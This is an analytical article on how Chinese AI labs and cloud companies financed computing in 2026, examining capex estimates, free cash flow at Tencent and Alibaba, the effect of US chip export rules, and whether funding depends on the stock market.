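Private companies have no daily share price to test their valuations, and the listings that would provide one have been slow to arrive. In July Moonshot told investors that it could list in Hong Kong in as little as six months. It first had to unwind a corporate structure with an overseas holding company, according to The Information's *Moonshot AI Files Confidentially for Hong Kong IPO*. Euronews' *Moonshot AI eyes Hong Kong IPO in early 2027* (2026) reported that by October Moonshot was aiming for early 2027 and DeepSeek was still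 raising money. DeepSeek has hired CITIC Securities for its Shanghai listing, according to China Money Network, but Fortune gave the second quarter of 2027 as the earliest date.

Anthropic's plans slipped too. In August the company was preparing to publish its prospectus as soon as the end of that month, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026) reported that in early September, traders on the betting site Polymarket put the chance of a listing by 31 October at 88.5 percent, and the chance that Anthropic would be worth at least $2 trillion on its first day at about 60 percent. The prospectus didn't appear until 26 October, too late for a listing that month. The delay makes a $2 trillion valuation slightly easier to justify, because at the $81 billion run rate Anthropic reported for the end of October, it would be 25 times annualized revenue instead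 of 31.

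## How much China is spending on AI infrastructure, and the limits set by cash and chips

A high valuation helps a lab mainly by making it easier to raise money, much of which it spends on computing. Chinese labs rent a lot of their computing from hyperscalers, so their growth depends partly on how many chips and data centres those companies can afford and obtain.

Capital expenditure, or capex, is spending on things that last for years, such as chips, servers and buildings. Free cash flow is what remains of the cash from running the business after that spending:

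free cash flow = cash from operations − capex

Suppose a cloud company collects $100 from customers in a year and pays $70 for staff, electricity and other running costs, so its operations bring in $30. If it also buys $50 of servers, its free cash flow is −$20, and it has to cover the $20 from savings, lenders or shareholders. It can still report a profit, because accountants spread the cost of the servers over the years they are used. If the servers last five years, only $10 of their cost counts in the first year, and the company reports a $20 profit.

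Tencent made a net profit of 65.1 billion yuan ($9.8 billion) in the third quarter of 2026 (Ganglani, *Alibaba and Tencent put their faith in Chinese chips*, 2026), but its free cash flow was −69.1 billion yuan (钛媒体, *腾讯控股：第三季度录得负自由现金流691亿元*, 2026).

### The total and the American comparison

The 13 companies in Rhodium Group's spending survey fall into four groups:

| Group | Companies |
|---|---|
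| Hyperscalers | Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu |
| Huawei and telecoms | Huawei, China Mobile, China Telecom, China Unicom |
| Frontier labs | Z.ai (Zhipu), MiniMax |
| Independent data centre operators | GDS, VNET, RangeIDC, Aofei |

Rhodium's forecast of 932 billion yuan ($139 billion) in AI infrastructure capex for 2026 means growth of 103 percent, after 33 percent in 2025. For 2027 it forecasts another 39 percent, to $193 billion. (Rhodium writes "over 1.2 trillion yuan" for 2027, but growth of 39 percent would bring the total to almost 1.3 trillion.) It puts American data centre investment in 2026 at around $800 billion:

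$139 billion ÷ $800 billion = 17 percent

China is therefore closer to the United States in spending than in model revenue, where it earns about a tenth as much. Annualized model revenue in China covers less than 8 percent of the year's capex, according to *China's AI financing gap* (Stan 2026). The American equivalent is 13 percent.

Those ratios don't show that Chinese companies are investing badly. Tencent, Baidu and the telecom operators spend heavily but aren't in the revenue count, and the American $800 billion includes data centres for companies other than OpenAI and Anthropic. Many of the chips in both countries also serve advertising, shopping and ordinary cloud customers. A data centre should earn money for years, so one year's revenue wouldn't be expected to cover its cost.

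The 17 percent also doesn't measure computing power, because domestic chips are generally less capable than Nvidia's best and higher prices can raise capex without adding computing. Alibaba gave more expensive chip components as one reason for its record capex in the second quarter, according to 虎嗅网's *阿里+腾讯，一个季度在AI上砸了1000亿* (2026). China also has less infrastructure from earlier years. *China's Tech Giants Keep AI Spending in Check, Making Bubble Unlikely* (Liu, 2025) reports a UBS estimate that leading Chinese internet companies spent about 400 billion yuan in 2025, roughly a tenth of what their American peers spent.

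Chinese companies have also rented Nvidia chips in data centres in other countries. Whoever builds those data centres records the capital spending, so China's capital spending alone does not include all the computing power that Chinese labs could use, at least until November 2026.

Moody's made its own count, and it is very close to Rhodium's:

| | Rhodium | Moody's |
|---|---|---|
| China, 2025 | About $65 billion (implied) | About $65 billion |
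| China, 2026 | $139 billion | About $140 billion |
| China, 2027 | $193 billion | About $165 billion |
| United States, 2026 | About $800 billion | Over $785 billion (six hyperscalers) |
| Chinese share, 2026 | 17% | 18% |

The Moody's figures come from Caixin Global and Crowdfund Insider's *Chinese Tech Giants Ramp Up AI Spending But Trail US Peers*. Dividing 932 billion yuan by 2.03 gives Rhodium's implied figure for 2025, 459 billion yuan, which is converted at the exchange rate UBS used that December. The two counts diverge in 2027. Moody's expects American spending to approach $1 trillion that year, which would make the Chinese share about 16.5 percent on Moody's forecast and 19 percent on Rhodium's. Whether China is catching up in spending depends on which forecast is right.

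In August, BOFIT (2026), a research institute of the Bank of Finland, described Chinese spending as roughly a tenth of American spending. That fits UBS's ratio for 2025 but overstates the gap in 2026, when American spending was about six times as large.

### Whether ByteDance is in the total

Rhodium wrongly calls Huawei a listed company, but the error is harmless because Huawei's spending counts whether or not it is listed. A more serious problem is that Rhodium names ByteDance's raised spending plan as the largest contributor to growth in 2026, even though ByteDance isn't one of the 13 companies whose capex the $139 billion is supposed to measure.

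The *Financial Times* reported in December 2025 that ByteDance planned capex of 160 billion yuan for 2026, up from 150 billion, according to Stocktwits' *China’s Tech Giants Race To Close AI Capex Gap With US Rivals*. Crowdfund Insider gives a later plan of up to $70 billion, or about 469 billion yuan. An increase from 150 billion to 469 billion would supply two thirds of the growth in Rhodium's total:

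(469 − 150) ÷ (932 − 459) = 67 percent

The 932 billion yuan total almost certainly includes ByteDance. Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu together spent 208 billion yuan in the first half of 2026. If they spent the same again in the second half, the other ten companies in the survey would have to spend 516 billion to reach the total without ByteDance, and six of those ten are small labs and data centre operators. Rhodium also says it derived the total from the spending plans of "major hyperscalers and telecoms", a description that fits ByteDance. The most likely explanation is that Rhodium studied the financing of the 13 companies but used a slightly different set for its capex forecast.

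Researchers at Renmin University expected Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance and the three telecom operators to invest 490 billion yuan in AI in 2025, according to China Banking News' *How China plans to fund its quest for AI dominance*. That is close to the 459 billion yuan implied by Rhodium's growth rate, although the Renmin figure was a forecast and the two samples differ.

If the total left ByteDance out, adding $70 billion would raise Chinese spending from 17 percent to 26 percent of American spending. If it includes ByteDance, as seems likely, a large part of the Chinese figure depends on the plans of a private company that publishes no accounts. 虎嗅网 could only guess that ByteDance's second-quarter capex was at least comparable to Tencent's. Rhodium can't have counted the full $70 billion unless it expected the other companies to slow their spending. Otherwise, ByteDance and the three hyperscalers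 would account for 885 billion of the 932 billion yuan, leaving only 47 billion for Huawei, the telecom operators and everyone else.

### Where the cash went

Rhodium Group compares free cash flow in 2025 with free cash flow in the first half of 2026:

| Companies | All of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu | 170 billion yuan | −16 billion yuan |
| Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle | $191 billion | $14 billion |

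The table compares all of 2025 with a half-year, so the drop is smaller than it first appears. In 2025 the Chinese companies averaged 85 billion yuan per half-year and the American ones about $96 billion. iFeng wrote that the Chinese companies had been at plus 170 billion yuan "a year earlier", which presents a full-year figure as a half-year one. Even with the 2025 figures halved, the drop is large in both countries.

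The Chinese companies' cash shortfall also arose mostly within a few months. In the second quarter of 2026, Alibaba's free cash flow was −44.7 billion yuan and Tencent's was −13.8 billion, 虎嗅网 reports. Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu were only 16 billion yuan short over the whole half-year, so they must have had a surplus of roughly 40 billion in the first quarter. This estimate leaves out Baidu's second quarter, but Baidu is much smaller. In the third quarter, Tencent's shortfall alone was larger than its and Alibaba's combined shortfall in the second.

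Tencent's figure for the third quarter breaks down as follows:

| Item | Billion yuan |
|---|---|
| Cash from operations | 2.6 |
| Payments for capex | −65.1 |
| Payments for media content | −4.6 |
| Lease payments | −2.0 |
| **Free cash flow** | **−69.1** |

Tencent made a profit of 65 billion yuan but got only 2.6 billion in cash from its operations, because it had paid in advance for computing. Capex then made its free cash flow negative. Without the prepayments, free cash flow would have been positive 16.9 billion yuan, 钛媒体 reports, so the prepayments came to 86 billion. Tencent paid out 151 billion yuan, or about $22.5 billion, in prepayments and capex in three months.

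Tencent had already made 51 billion yuan of AI-related prepayments in the second quarter, according to Rhodium, almost as much as its capex. Without them, the three hyperscalers' combined free cash flow for the half-year would have been positive 35 billion yuan instead of negative 16 billion. The deficit is real, because the money has left the company. But capex figures understate what Tencent spends on AI, and its cash flow will recover somewhat once it is using the computing it has already paid for.

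Tencent could afford this for a while. According to its third-quarter results, its cash exceeded its debts by 102.4 billion yuan in September 2025 and by 58.2 billion in June 2026, but by the end of September 2026 its debts exceeded its cash by 13.7 billion. That is a small net debt for a company of its size, and it has plenty of room to borrow, but it no longer has spare cash from earlier years to draw on.

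The investment bank Jefferies is not very worried about Chinese cloud companies' spending, according to the Chinese finance site JRJ (2026). In the second quarter, their capex equaled 25 percent of their total sales, compared with 33 percent for American cloud companies. As a share of cloud revenue alone, capex was higher for the Chinese companies, at 176 percent compared with 130 percent, but over four quarters it averaged 111 percent for the Chinese companies and 119 percent for the American ones. Jefferies also argues that Tencent and Alibaba can earn back the cost of chips through better-targeted advertising, better shopping recommendations and cheaper software development, while American cloud companies have to earn it back by selling cloud services.

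That contrast is overstated, since Google also sells advertising and Amazon also runs a large online shop. Tencent's accounts suggest that advertising profits help fund AI spending, but only a little. Its advertising revenue rose by 19 percent in a year, which the company credits partly to AI. Quarterly gross profit from advertising rose by only about 2 billion yuan, because AI running costs and content for short dramas took much of the extra revenue. Tencent's capital spending in the same quarter was 81.4 billion yuan. The slowdown in household spending that worries Rhodium could leave even less advertising profit for AI.

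### How to tell whether chips or money is the tighter limit

A company can add only as much computing as the scarcer of the two allows:

chips bought = the smaller of (money ÷ price per chip) and (chips on offer)

To use invented numbers, suppose a company has $1 billion to spend on chips priced at $20,000 each, enough for 50,000. If suppliers can deliver only 30,000, another $1 billion wouldn't get the company any more chips. If they can deliver 80,000, money is the limit, and looser export rules wouldn't help. Both limits can also apply at once. If sellers respond to the shortage in the first case by raising the price to $33,000, the company can afford only about 30,000 chips, which is also all that suppliers can deliver.

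So it isn't enough to observe that Chinese companies have negative cash flow or that they complain about chips. What helps is to see how a company behaves when one of the two limits changes:

| Evidence | Points to |
|---|---|
| A company with plenty of cash spends little | Chips |
| Spending jumps as soon as supply improves | Chips |
| A company pays far in advance to secure computing | Mostly chips |
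| A company builds as soon as it has raised money | Money |
| A company cuts its plans although chips are available | Money |

Tencent's record is the most useful because the company publishes its spending every quarter. Its capex fell during 2025 because it had trouble getting AI chips, according to Rhodium, while Alibaba could make its own and had better access to data centres abroad. Tencent wasn't short of money, since it spent only 13.0 billion yuan in the third quarter of 2025, when it had 102.4 billion in net cash.

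The supply of chips improved in 2026. SMIC, China's biggest contract chipmaker, delivered more, and in August Nvidia began shipping China its H200, a powerful chip though not its best. Tencent's capex rose from 31.9 billion yuan in the first quarter to 52.8 billion in the second and 81.4 billion in the third. Tencent counts land, offices and intellectual property as capex as well as servers, but these are unlikely to explain a third-quarter figure six times that of a year earlier. The increase is what one would expect from a company that had been waiting for chips. It also fits Goldman Sachs' estimate that Chinese companies have traditionally spent 50 to 75 percent of their capex on foreign chips, which leaves them little to build when they can't get those chips.

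DeepSeek is the best example of a developer limited by cash. Stan reports that its founder, Liang Wenfeng, said "we simply can't afford to train the largest models". 虎嗅网 notes that one of the first things DeepSeek did after raising money was to build a large data centre. The new money changed its plans, so chips were not the only obstacle.

Moonshot's decision to turn away subscribers in July can support either view, because a richer company could perhaps have rented more computing.

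Rhodium's Logan Wright told *The New York Times* that financing constraints "will be probably more decisive" in the long run, according to Stan. Stan also compares private investment in AI in 2025, which was $12.4 billion in China and $285.9 billion in the United States. That gap is much wider than the one in capex, and it matters most to labs that have no shopping site or video app to fund them.

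Wei Sun, an analyst at Counterpoint Research, emphasizes chips. In EconoTimes' *Chinese AI model development slows as US chip curbs tighten* (2026), Sun attributes delayed models and slower cloud growth to American export controls. Sun and Wright don't necessarily disagree, because Sun was explaining events in November 2026 and Wright was talking about the long run, when companies could also be short of money.

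### What changed in November

Rhodium warned in September that tension between the US and Chinese governments could close off both chips and remote access to them later in the year. That happened on 19 November, when a rule from the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) came into force. BIS (2026) said the rule was meant to stop companies from getting round the existing limits by using chips remotely in other countries.

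The main changes, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), are:

- Data centres that use advanced American chips need a licence to provide "significant" computing to companies based in China, or to subsidiaries of Chinese parents.
- Exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for qualifying American-owned customers.
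- Chip factories outside China have fewer ways to show that an advanced chip made for an unapproved designer falls outside the controls.

The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, had estimated in October that remote access to computing rented abroad could supply about a third of China's AI computing by the end of 2027, according to Chan (2026), in *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout*. Nvidia also said it was no longer shipping chips including the H200, so the supply that had opened in August ended after about three months.

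The third change affects the obvious substitute, chips designed by Chinese companies. Some of these companies rely on TSMC in Taiwan or Samsung in South Korea to make their AI chips. TSMC has suspended some of their advanced orders and is steering them towards much older manufacturing processes, according to a Reuters report published by AsiaOne, *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* (2026). That leaves more of the work to China's SMIC, which has had trouble expanding.

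Tencent and Alibaba reported results the same week, and both distinguished between training new models and running existing ones (inference). James Mitchell, Tencent's chief strategy officer, saw no impact on the cloud business because it mainly runs inference, which needs only a "surprisingly limited number" of domestic chips. But Martin Lau, Tencent's president, said the next version of its Hunyuan model would take longer to train, adding, "It sets everyone back in China."

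Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, was more confident about training. Ganglani quotes him as saying that Alibaba's own T-Head chips can already train very large models. But he doesn't expect production to increase until 2027 or 2028. He also said cloud growth, which was 53 percent in the latest quarter, could slow to between 30 and 45 percent before returning to 50 percent or more by 2028. The two men's admissions about delays are more informative than their confident statements, because both had reasons to reassure investors about the cloud business.

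The labs seem to have fewer alternatives. AsiaOne reports that Z.ai has fallen behind schedule with its next flagship model, and that Moonshot warned its major releases could come more than a year apart instead of every six months. Z.ai had raised $5 billion in September, which suggests that money is not its main problem.

Tencent had planned to spend at least 30 billion yuan on Nvidia chips in 2027, but it may move as much as half of its budget for buying and renting Nvidia hardware to Chinese suppliers, mainly Huawei and Enflame, a chipmaker Tencent backs. Alibaba intends to spend more on T-Head, and ByteDance more on chips it designs itself. All three have money to spend on domestic chips, but AsiaOne's sources say Chinese factories can't keep up with demand. So at the end of 2026, chips limited the hyperscalers more than cash did, and the same was probably true of the best-funded labs.

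This makes Rhodium's forecast for 2027 look too high. Three of AsiaOne's sources expect AI investment by Chinese cloud providers to slow, and one expects Tencent's spending to fall below its 2026 level. Wu said Alibaba might lower its long-term target of 20 gigawatts of data centre capacity, which would also reduce its planned capex. Alibaba's capex had already dropped from 67.7 billion yuan in the second quarter to 50.5 billion in the third, before the rule, but that may mean little because Alibaba says its purchases come in cycles. If Chinese spending stayed at $139 billion while American spending reached $1 trillion, Chinese spending would fall from 17 percent of American spending to 14 percent.

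Free cash flow could improve at the same time, since companies keep the money they can't spend, so a recovery in Tencent's cash flow in 2027 would not prove that its AI business had started to pay for itself. It would be better news if capex stayed high and revenue from cloud customers and advertisers grew enough to cover it.

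## Where the money comes from and whether it depends on the stock market

A company with negative free cash flow has to cover the shortfall from savings, lenders or new shareholders. Suppose a cloud company needs 100 million yuan for servers. If a bank lends it the money for five years at 2.8 percent, the company pays 14 million yuan in interest over that time and then repays the 100 million, whether or not the servers have earned anything. If it instead sells new shares amounting to a tenth of the company, it has nothing to repay, but the new shareholders own a tenth of its future profits. If it later makes a profit of 200 million yuan a year, their share is 20 million a year.

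AI labs mostly raise money by selling shares, because they lose money and own little that a bank would want. A bank earns only interest however well a company does, so it looks for a borrower with a steady income or property that the bank could sell. Shareholders may lose everything but may also make many times their stake, so they may be willing to back a company that is losing money.

### The channels and their conditions

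A company's simplest source of funding is its own profits, because it can spend them without an outsider's agreement. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance can do this on a large scale, unlike the labs. DeepSeek was a partial exception, because for years its founder's hedge fund financed it with earnings from trading Chinese shares.

Bank loans are cheap in China. Tencent's long-term yuan loans carried a typical rate of 2.8 percent in 2025, according to Huxiu's *美国智库替中国AI算了一笔账* (2026), a November article that combines Rhodium's findings with other sources. In September 2026, ByteDance reportedly borrowed $29.6 billion through a syndicated loan, in which about 30 banks outside mainland China each lent a part.

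A bond is a loan divided into pieces that investors can trade. The borrower pays interest and repays the money on a fixed date. It also has to publish enough about its finances for strangers to judge the risk.

Private equity and venture capital funds buy shares in companies that aren't yet on a stock exchange, hoping to sell them later for more. ChinaTalk reports that more than 80 percent of these deals in China include a redemption clause, which obliges the company to buy back the investor's stake, with interest, if it misses a target. About two thirds of the time, the founder is personally liable too. One common target is a deadline for listing on a stock exchange, so if the market is closed to new listings, the company can end up having to repay the investment like a debt.

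Once a company is listed, anyone can buy its shares, and it has to publish accounts. It can also raise more money quickly through a placing, which is a sale of new shares to selected large investors at close to the market price.

State money mostly comes through government guidance funds, which buy shares to promote industries the government considers important. By the end of 2024, investors had committed 7.7 trillion yuan to these funds but had not paid in all of it. National funds usually pass money to regional funds, which pass it to smaller funds, often run by private investors. Local officials commonly require a company to invest some of the money in their area. The national funds may nominally wait 15 to 20 years for a return, but ChinaTalk found that the people who choose the investments often want results within three to five years, partly because officials change posts that frequently.

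### American bonds and Chinese shares

Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle raised $90 billion from debt after repayments in 2025 and $163 billion in the first half of 2026, mainly through long-term bonds, according to Rhodium Group. Their average monthly net borrowing rose from $7.5 billion to about $27 billion.

Compared with an average half-year in 2025, their net borrowing rose by $118 billion, which more than made up for a fall of about $82 billion in their free cash flow.

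Huxiu's November article cites two signs that bond buyers were becoming more cautious. Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, found that investors ordered nearly $5 of bonds for every dollar the big technology companies offered in February, but less than $2 in July. In July, Amazon also had to pay an extra 0.18 to 0.21 percentage points of interest to sell the longest-dated part of a $25 billion issue. Amazon could still borrow, and an extra 0.2 points adds only $2 million a year in interest on each $1 billion.

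AI companies in China raised 282 billion yuan ($42 billion) in equity between the start of 2026 and 21 August, iFeng reports. Z.ai, MiniMax, DeepSeek and Moonshot raised about 9 billion yuan in all of 2025 and 179 billion ($27 billion) in the first eight months of 2026, a 20-fold increase in total and a 30-fold increase in the monthly average. The 2026 figure includes public share sales by Z.ai and MiniMax, while the 2025 figure covers only private funding.

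It is slightly misleading to contrast American bonds with Chinese shares, because the American bonds belong to hyperscalers and much of the Chinese equity went to labs. Comparing similar companies makes the two countries look more alike:

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperscalers | Own cash and bonds ($163 billion of net debt in half a year) | Own cash and bank loans ($29.6 billion for ByteDance in September) |
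| Frontier labs | Shares (over $80 billion for Anthropic in November) | Shares ($27 billion for four labs in eight months) |

Anthropic's figure comes from a *New York Times* report quoted in Political Wire's *China’s AI Ambitions Are Running Into a Money Problem* (2026). The company raised the money in a single stock listing, which brought in three times as much as the four Chinese labs had raised in eight months. American labs also rely on shareholders, but theirs are far richer. Venture funds invested $267 billion in the United States in the first quarter of 2026 and $20 billion in China, according to Yap's *China's AI startups can match the U.S.'s models* (2026). Yap runs the Asian business of EquitiesFirst, a lender, and so has an interest in arguing that Chinese start-ups need other sources of money, but the gap is far too wide for that to matter.

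Foreign investors used to fill some of the funding gap. ChinaTalk reports that deals involving them fell from 54.8 percent of the value of Chinese venture investment in 2018 to about 20 percent in 2023, as relations with the United States worsened and Washington prepared to restrict American investment in Chinese AI.

Limited private funding helps explain why Chinese labs go public so early. Z.ai listed right after a year in which it earned $105 million, while OpenAI was still private at $40 billion of ARR. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told *Fortune* in September that the company wouldn't list in 2026 and felt no financial pressure to do so.

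### Z.ai's three sales

Z.ai raised money from the stock market three times in nine months, according to Huxiu:

| Date in 2026 | What Z.ai sold | Raised |
|---|---|---|
| January | Shares in its initial public offering | About 4 billion yuan ($0.6 billion) |
| July | More shares, in a placing | About 27 billion yuan ($4.0 billion) |
| 13 September | New shares and convertible bonds | $5 billion |

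The total of $9.6 billion is about 90 times what Z.ai earned in 2025.

The share price made the difference between January and July. At the offer price of HK$116.20, Z.ai had to sell about 40 million shares to raise 4 billion yuan. At HK$1,107, the price on 17 July, it could raise 27 billion yuan by selling about 29 million. It got almost seven times as much money for fewer shares. (The exact number depends on the day and on the discount, since companies usually sell placings a little below the market price.)

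When its share price falls, a company has to sell more shares to raise the same amount. On 20 October Z.ai's shares were below HK$500. To raise the July sum at that price, Z.ai would have had to sell at least 63 million shares, or nearly 14 percent of the company instead of about 6 percent. Existing shareholders would probably object well before the company ran out of buyers.

The September bonds also depended on the share price. A convertible bond lets the holder swap it for a fixed number of shares. Suppose a bond costs $1,000 and converts into ten shares. If the shares rise to $150 each, the holder takes shares worth $1,500. If they fall to $50, the holder keeps the bond and gets the $1,000 back when it matures. Z.ai's bonds are zero-coupon, so they pay no interest, and investors accept this only because they hope to profit from a rise in the shares. If the shares don't rise enough, Z.ai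 has to find cash to repay the bonds at a time when selling new shares would be especially expensive.

Z.ai would have struggled to carry an ordinary loan. At its August ARR and a gross margin of 26 percent, its gross profit is about $416 million a year. Interest of 2.8 percent on $5 billion would take a third of that, and a bank would surely charge a lab with heavy losses more than it charges Tencent. Repaying the $5 billion would take all of Z.ai's gross profit for 12 years, leaving nothing for research.

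### Rhodium's argument

Rhodium Group concludes that further expansion probably depends on the stock market because AI revenue is too small, the hyperscalers' older businesses are exposed to weak household spending, companies have not turned to bonds, and state money goes more to chips than to labs.

The conclusion doesn't quite follow, because Rhodium also finds that Chinese companies rely heavily on bank loans. Reaching it requires assuming that banks can't or won't lend much more.

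Logan Wright made a narrower claim to CNBC, that China's frontier labs will depend heavily on a good stock market. That claim is easier to defend because banks have little reason to lend to the labs.

### Revenue and household spending

The seven developers' ARR covers less than 8 percent of the year's capex, and the cloud businesses that rent out the new servers don't make enough to fill the gap. Alibaba's cloud had an adjusted operating margin of about 10 percent in the first half of 2026, compared with 39 percent for Amazon's and 34 percent for Google's, according to Huxiu's November article. At that margin, the cloud business made a profit of about $0.7 billion on second-quarter revenue of $7.1 billion, while Alibaba's capex that quarter was about $10 billion. Eddie Wu thinks the margin can reach 20 percent, but that would still leave most of the capex to be funded some other way. Alibaba's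 AI applications lost 14 billion yuan in the second quarter on revenue of 3 billion yuan.

The evidence on household spending is weaker. In 2025, 57 percent of the hyperscalers' revenue came from shopping, entertainment and advertising tied to consumption in China. Alibaba's e-commerce profit fell by 44 percent in its financial year to March 2026, mainly because of a price war with JD.com and Meituan. That profit recovered strongly in the July–September quarter as Alibaba cut its losses on rapid delivery. Tencent's advertising revenue grew by 22 percent in the second quarter, to 43.6 billion yuan. Slow household spending presumably makes price wars worse, but competition explains the swings in Alibaba's profit better.

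Even so, Alibaba used more than profits to pay for its expansion. The Bamboo Works' *China’s AI advances mask widening gap in private capital investment* reports that Alibaba's capex rose 75 percent in the second quarter while its net profit fell 75 percent, and that it then raised about $10.2 billion by selling new shares. That is almost exactly what it spent on capex in the quarter. This is the best evidence that the stock market matters to hyperscalers as well as labs, although Alibaba could probably have borrowed the money.

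### Whether companies could borrow more

Rhodium Group's statement that Chinese AI companies have not turned to bonds is a little too strong. Tencent and Baidu both have long-term yuan bonds at about 2.6 percent interest, and Z.ai's September sale included bonds of a kind. Chinese companies do use bonds much less than their American counterparts, but interest rates don't explain the difference, since American hyperscalers pay more, about 4.4 percent, on their long-term bonds.

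Bonds look slightly cheaper than Tencent's bank loans, at 2.6 percent against 2.8, a difference of 200 million yuan a year on 100 billion yuan. According to Huxiu's November article, Rhodium says companies prefer loans partly because banks require less disclosure and partly because Chinese banks like data centres as collateral. Both reasons suggest that companies choose loans and could use bonds if they had to. Tencent made a profit of 65 billion yuan in the third quarter and had only 13.7 billion of net debt. If it borrowed the equivalent of a year's profit at 2.6 percent, the annual interest would take 2.6 percent of that profit.

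The bond market could therefore open to the hyperscalers fairly easily. It would do little for the labs, whose problem is repayment.

ByteDance's loan is the most important piece of evidence on bank lending. At $29.6 billion, or about 198 billion yuan, it is larger than everything the four labs raised in eight months, and it equals 42 percent of the $70 billion that ByteDance may spend on capex in 2026. ByteDance is also the company that adds most to the growth in China's AI spending that year. If most of the extra money comes from one company, and that company borrows abroad, a large part of the 2026 expansion doesn't depend on the stock market at all. It depends on foreign banks, which brings political risks of its own. (Part of the loan may replace older debts or pay for other things.)

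Chinese banks already lend heavily to technology. Their loans to small technology companies grew 21.2 percent in 2024 to 3.27 trillion yuan, according to China Banking News. Only some of that increase of about 570 billion yuan can have gone to AI. But Yap points out that bad loans elsewhere are rising, which could make the state banks more cautious.

The risks are easier to see in leasing. A leasing company buys servers and rents them to an operator, or an operator sells its own servers to the leasing company and rents them back to raise cash. Leasing was involved in 54.3 percent of new computing-centre projects in China in the first half of 2026, according to Huxiu's November article. One company in Sichuan went bankrupt after using borrowed money and sale-and-leaseback deals to buy AI chips, and 15 licensed leasing companies suffered direct losses in the second quarter. A lender that seizes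 land can usually wait for a better price, but chips lose value as newer ones appear, and nobody knows what a two-year-old chip will sell for.

Data centre operators can also raise money through real estate investment trusts, which collect rent and pay it to investors, who can trade their units on an exchange. In August 2025 GDS and RangeIDC, both in Rhodium's survey, launched the first Chinese trusts open to the public that hold data centres. The trusts suit buildings with long-term tenants. Labs that rent their computing can't raise money this way because they have no data centres to put into a trust.

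### State money for chips and for labs

iFeng reports that state funds and related institutions supplied about 25 percent of direct investment in Chinese AI in 2026. They supplied 47 percent in chips and servers, and banks, most of them state-owned, supplied another 14 percent. Huxiu's November article gives the same percentages for chips and servers but says they cover the period since 2023. It puts the government's direct share at about 30 percent in AI cloud companies and says private money leads in models and applications.

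Banks can accept chips and servers as collateral, and officials can count them. This hardware also reduces China's dependence on American suppliers. Most of a lab's value, however, is in what a few hundred researchers know, and those researchers can leave.

But state investors do invest in AI labs. WireScreen (2026), which traces company ownership, found that 18 government bodies held 18.1 percent of Moonshot's Beijing company, partly through several layers of other companies. Caixin's *China’s Tech Sector Catches AI Funding Fever* named state-backed funds, the national social security fund and Hangzhou's state investors as possible backers of DeepSeek's first outside round, which was closed to foreigners.

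The totals also fit Rhodium's view that the state favours chips. The state's quarter of the 282 billion yuan is about 70 billion. The four labs raised 179 billion, which leaves 103 billion for everyone else. If the state supplied 47 percent of that remainder, its highest reported share in any part of the industry, that accounts for 48 billion of its money. The other 22 billion would have gone to the labs, making up about 12 percent of what they raised, much less than 47 percent. This is a rough estimate, since the figures may not cover the same period or the same kinds of deal.

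The state could decide to do more, and the country could afford it, since AI will make up only 1.5 to 2 percent of all investment in China even in 2027. In its preface to Rhodium Group's *The Next Generation of Chinese Industrial Policy* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce describes state intervention in the economy as broader than ever. Caixin Global's *Beijing Bets on New Policy Tool to Bolster Emerging Sector Investment* (2025) describes new funds, owned by the state's policy banks, that can buy shares in projects in emerging industries or lend to the projects' parent companies.

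Cytera (2026), in *The AI Financial Fault Line*, argues that this gives China an advantage in a slump. Private American investors might stop building, while Chinese state funds and banks could refinance weak projects and direct public buyers to Chinese suppliers. Rhodium's earlier report, *The Mountain is High, the Lead Investor is Far Away*, partly supports this. It found that Chinese banks often renew loans to weak companies because writing the loans off would reduce the banks' profits. But Cytera describes Chinese AI finance as mainly a state system, and about three quarters of direct investment in 2026 came from outside the state. The argument is convincing for chip factories and data centres, but it applies much less to the investors currently buying shares in Moonshot.

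Solar panels and electric vehicles are the usual precedents for wider government support. ChinaTalk reports that about 500 electric-vehicle ventures appeared between 2015 and 2019, helped by subsidies, tax breaks and easy licensing. Roughly 400 closed after the subsidies began to shrink, but the survivors could make cars very cheaply, and in 2025 BYD overtook Tesla as the largest seller of battery-electric cars. If AI follows the same course, the industry will survive a bad stock market, which would be a success for the government, but most of its companies will fail and many shareholders will lose heavily.

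Funding the labs would also cost the government a lot. They raised about 22 billion yuan a month in the first eight months of 2026. At that pace, the 60 billion yuan national AI fund that the government created in January 2025 for early-stage companies would last under three months, and the 344 billion yuan third phase of its chip fund would last about 15 months. Local governments have less to spare than they once did. Their venture funds get part of their money from land sales, and the number of new funds fell from an average of 238 a year between 2013 and 2018 to 115 a year since 2019, according to Stanford SCCEI's *Government Venture Capital and AI Development in China*.

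The state is more likely to help in cheaper ways. It can subsidize computing or have state companies buy from Chinese labs, and neither would appear in figures for equity investment. It can also support share prices. China Banking News' *Why China believes it will win the global AI race* describes planned reforms under which officials would support the stock market more openly, making it easier for technology companies to raise money there. The labs would still depend on the stock market, which would itself depend partly on the state.

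### What happened when shares fell

Falling share prices in the autumn of 2026 partly tested Rhodium's conclusion. The STAR 50, an index of large companies on Shanghai's technology board, fell by 43 percent between late July and 20 November, Stan reports, and Z.ai's shares lost more than half their value between 17 July and 20 October.

The strongest labs kept raising money anyway. Z.ai raised its $5 billion in September, when its shares were already well below their peak. In October DeepSeek completed a $15 billion private round, almost double its original target, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly raises $15 billion ahead of potential Shanghai IPO* (2026). That round was larger than all the private AI investment that Stanford's AI Index counted in China in 2025, although the index probably misses a lot of state money. Smaller companies found investors too. SiliconFlow, which hosts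 other developers' models, announced nearly 900 million yuan in new funding in September, according to Caixin's *模型服务商硅基流动完成近9亿元新融资 年内累计融资近29亿元* (2026).

DeepSeek's funding round is the hardest fact to reconcile with Rhodium's conclusion. The backers included Tencent and the battery maker CATL, according to *China's tech giants double AI spending to $139bn* (2026). Such companies may want access to the technology as much as a profit on the shares, and they can pay with money from their own businesses. WireScreen found that Tencent had invested in all five start-ups that WireScreen calls China's AI tigers, and Alibaba in three. Alibaba was also MiniMax's largest outside shareholder, with 12.6 percent.

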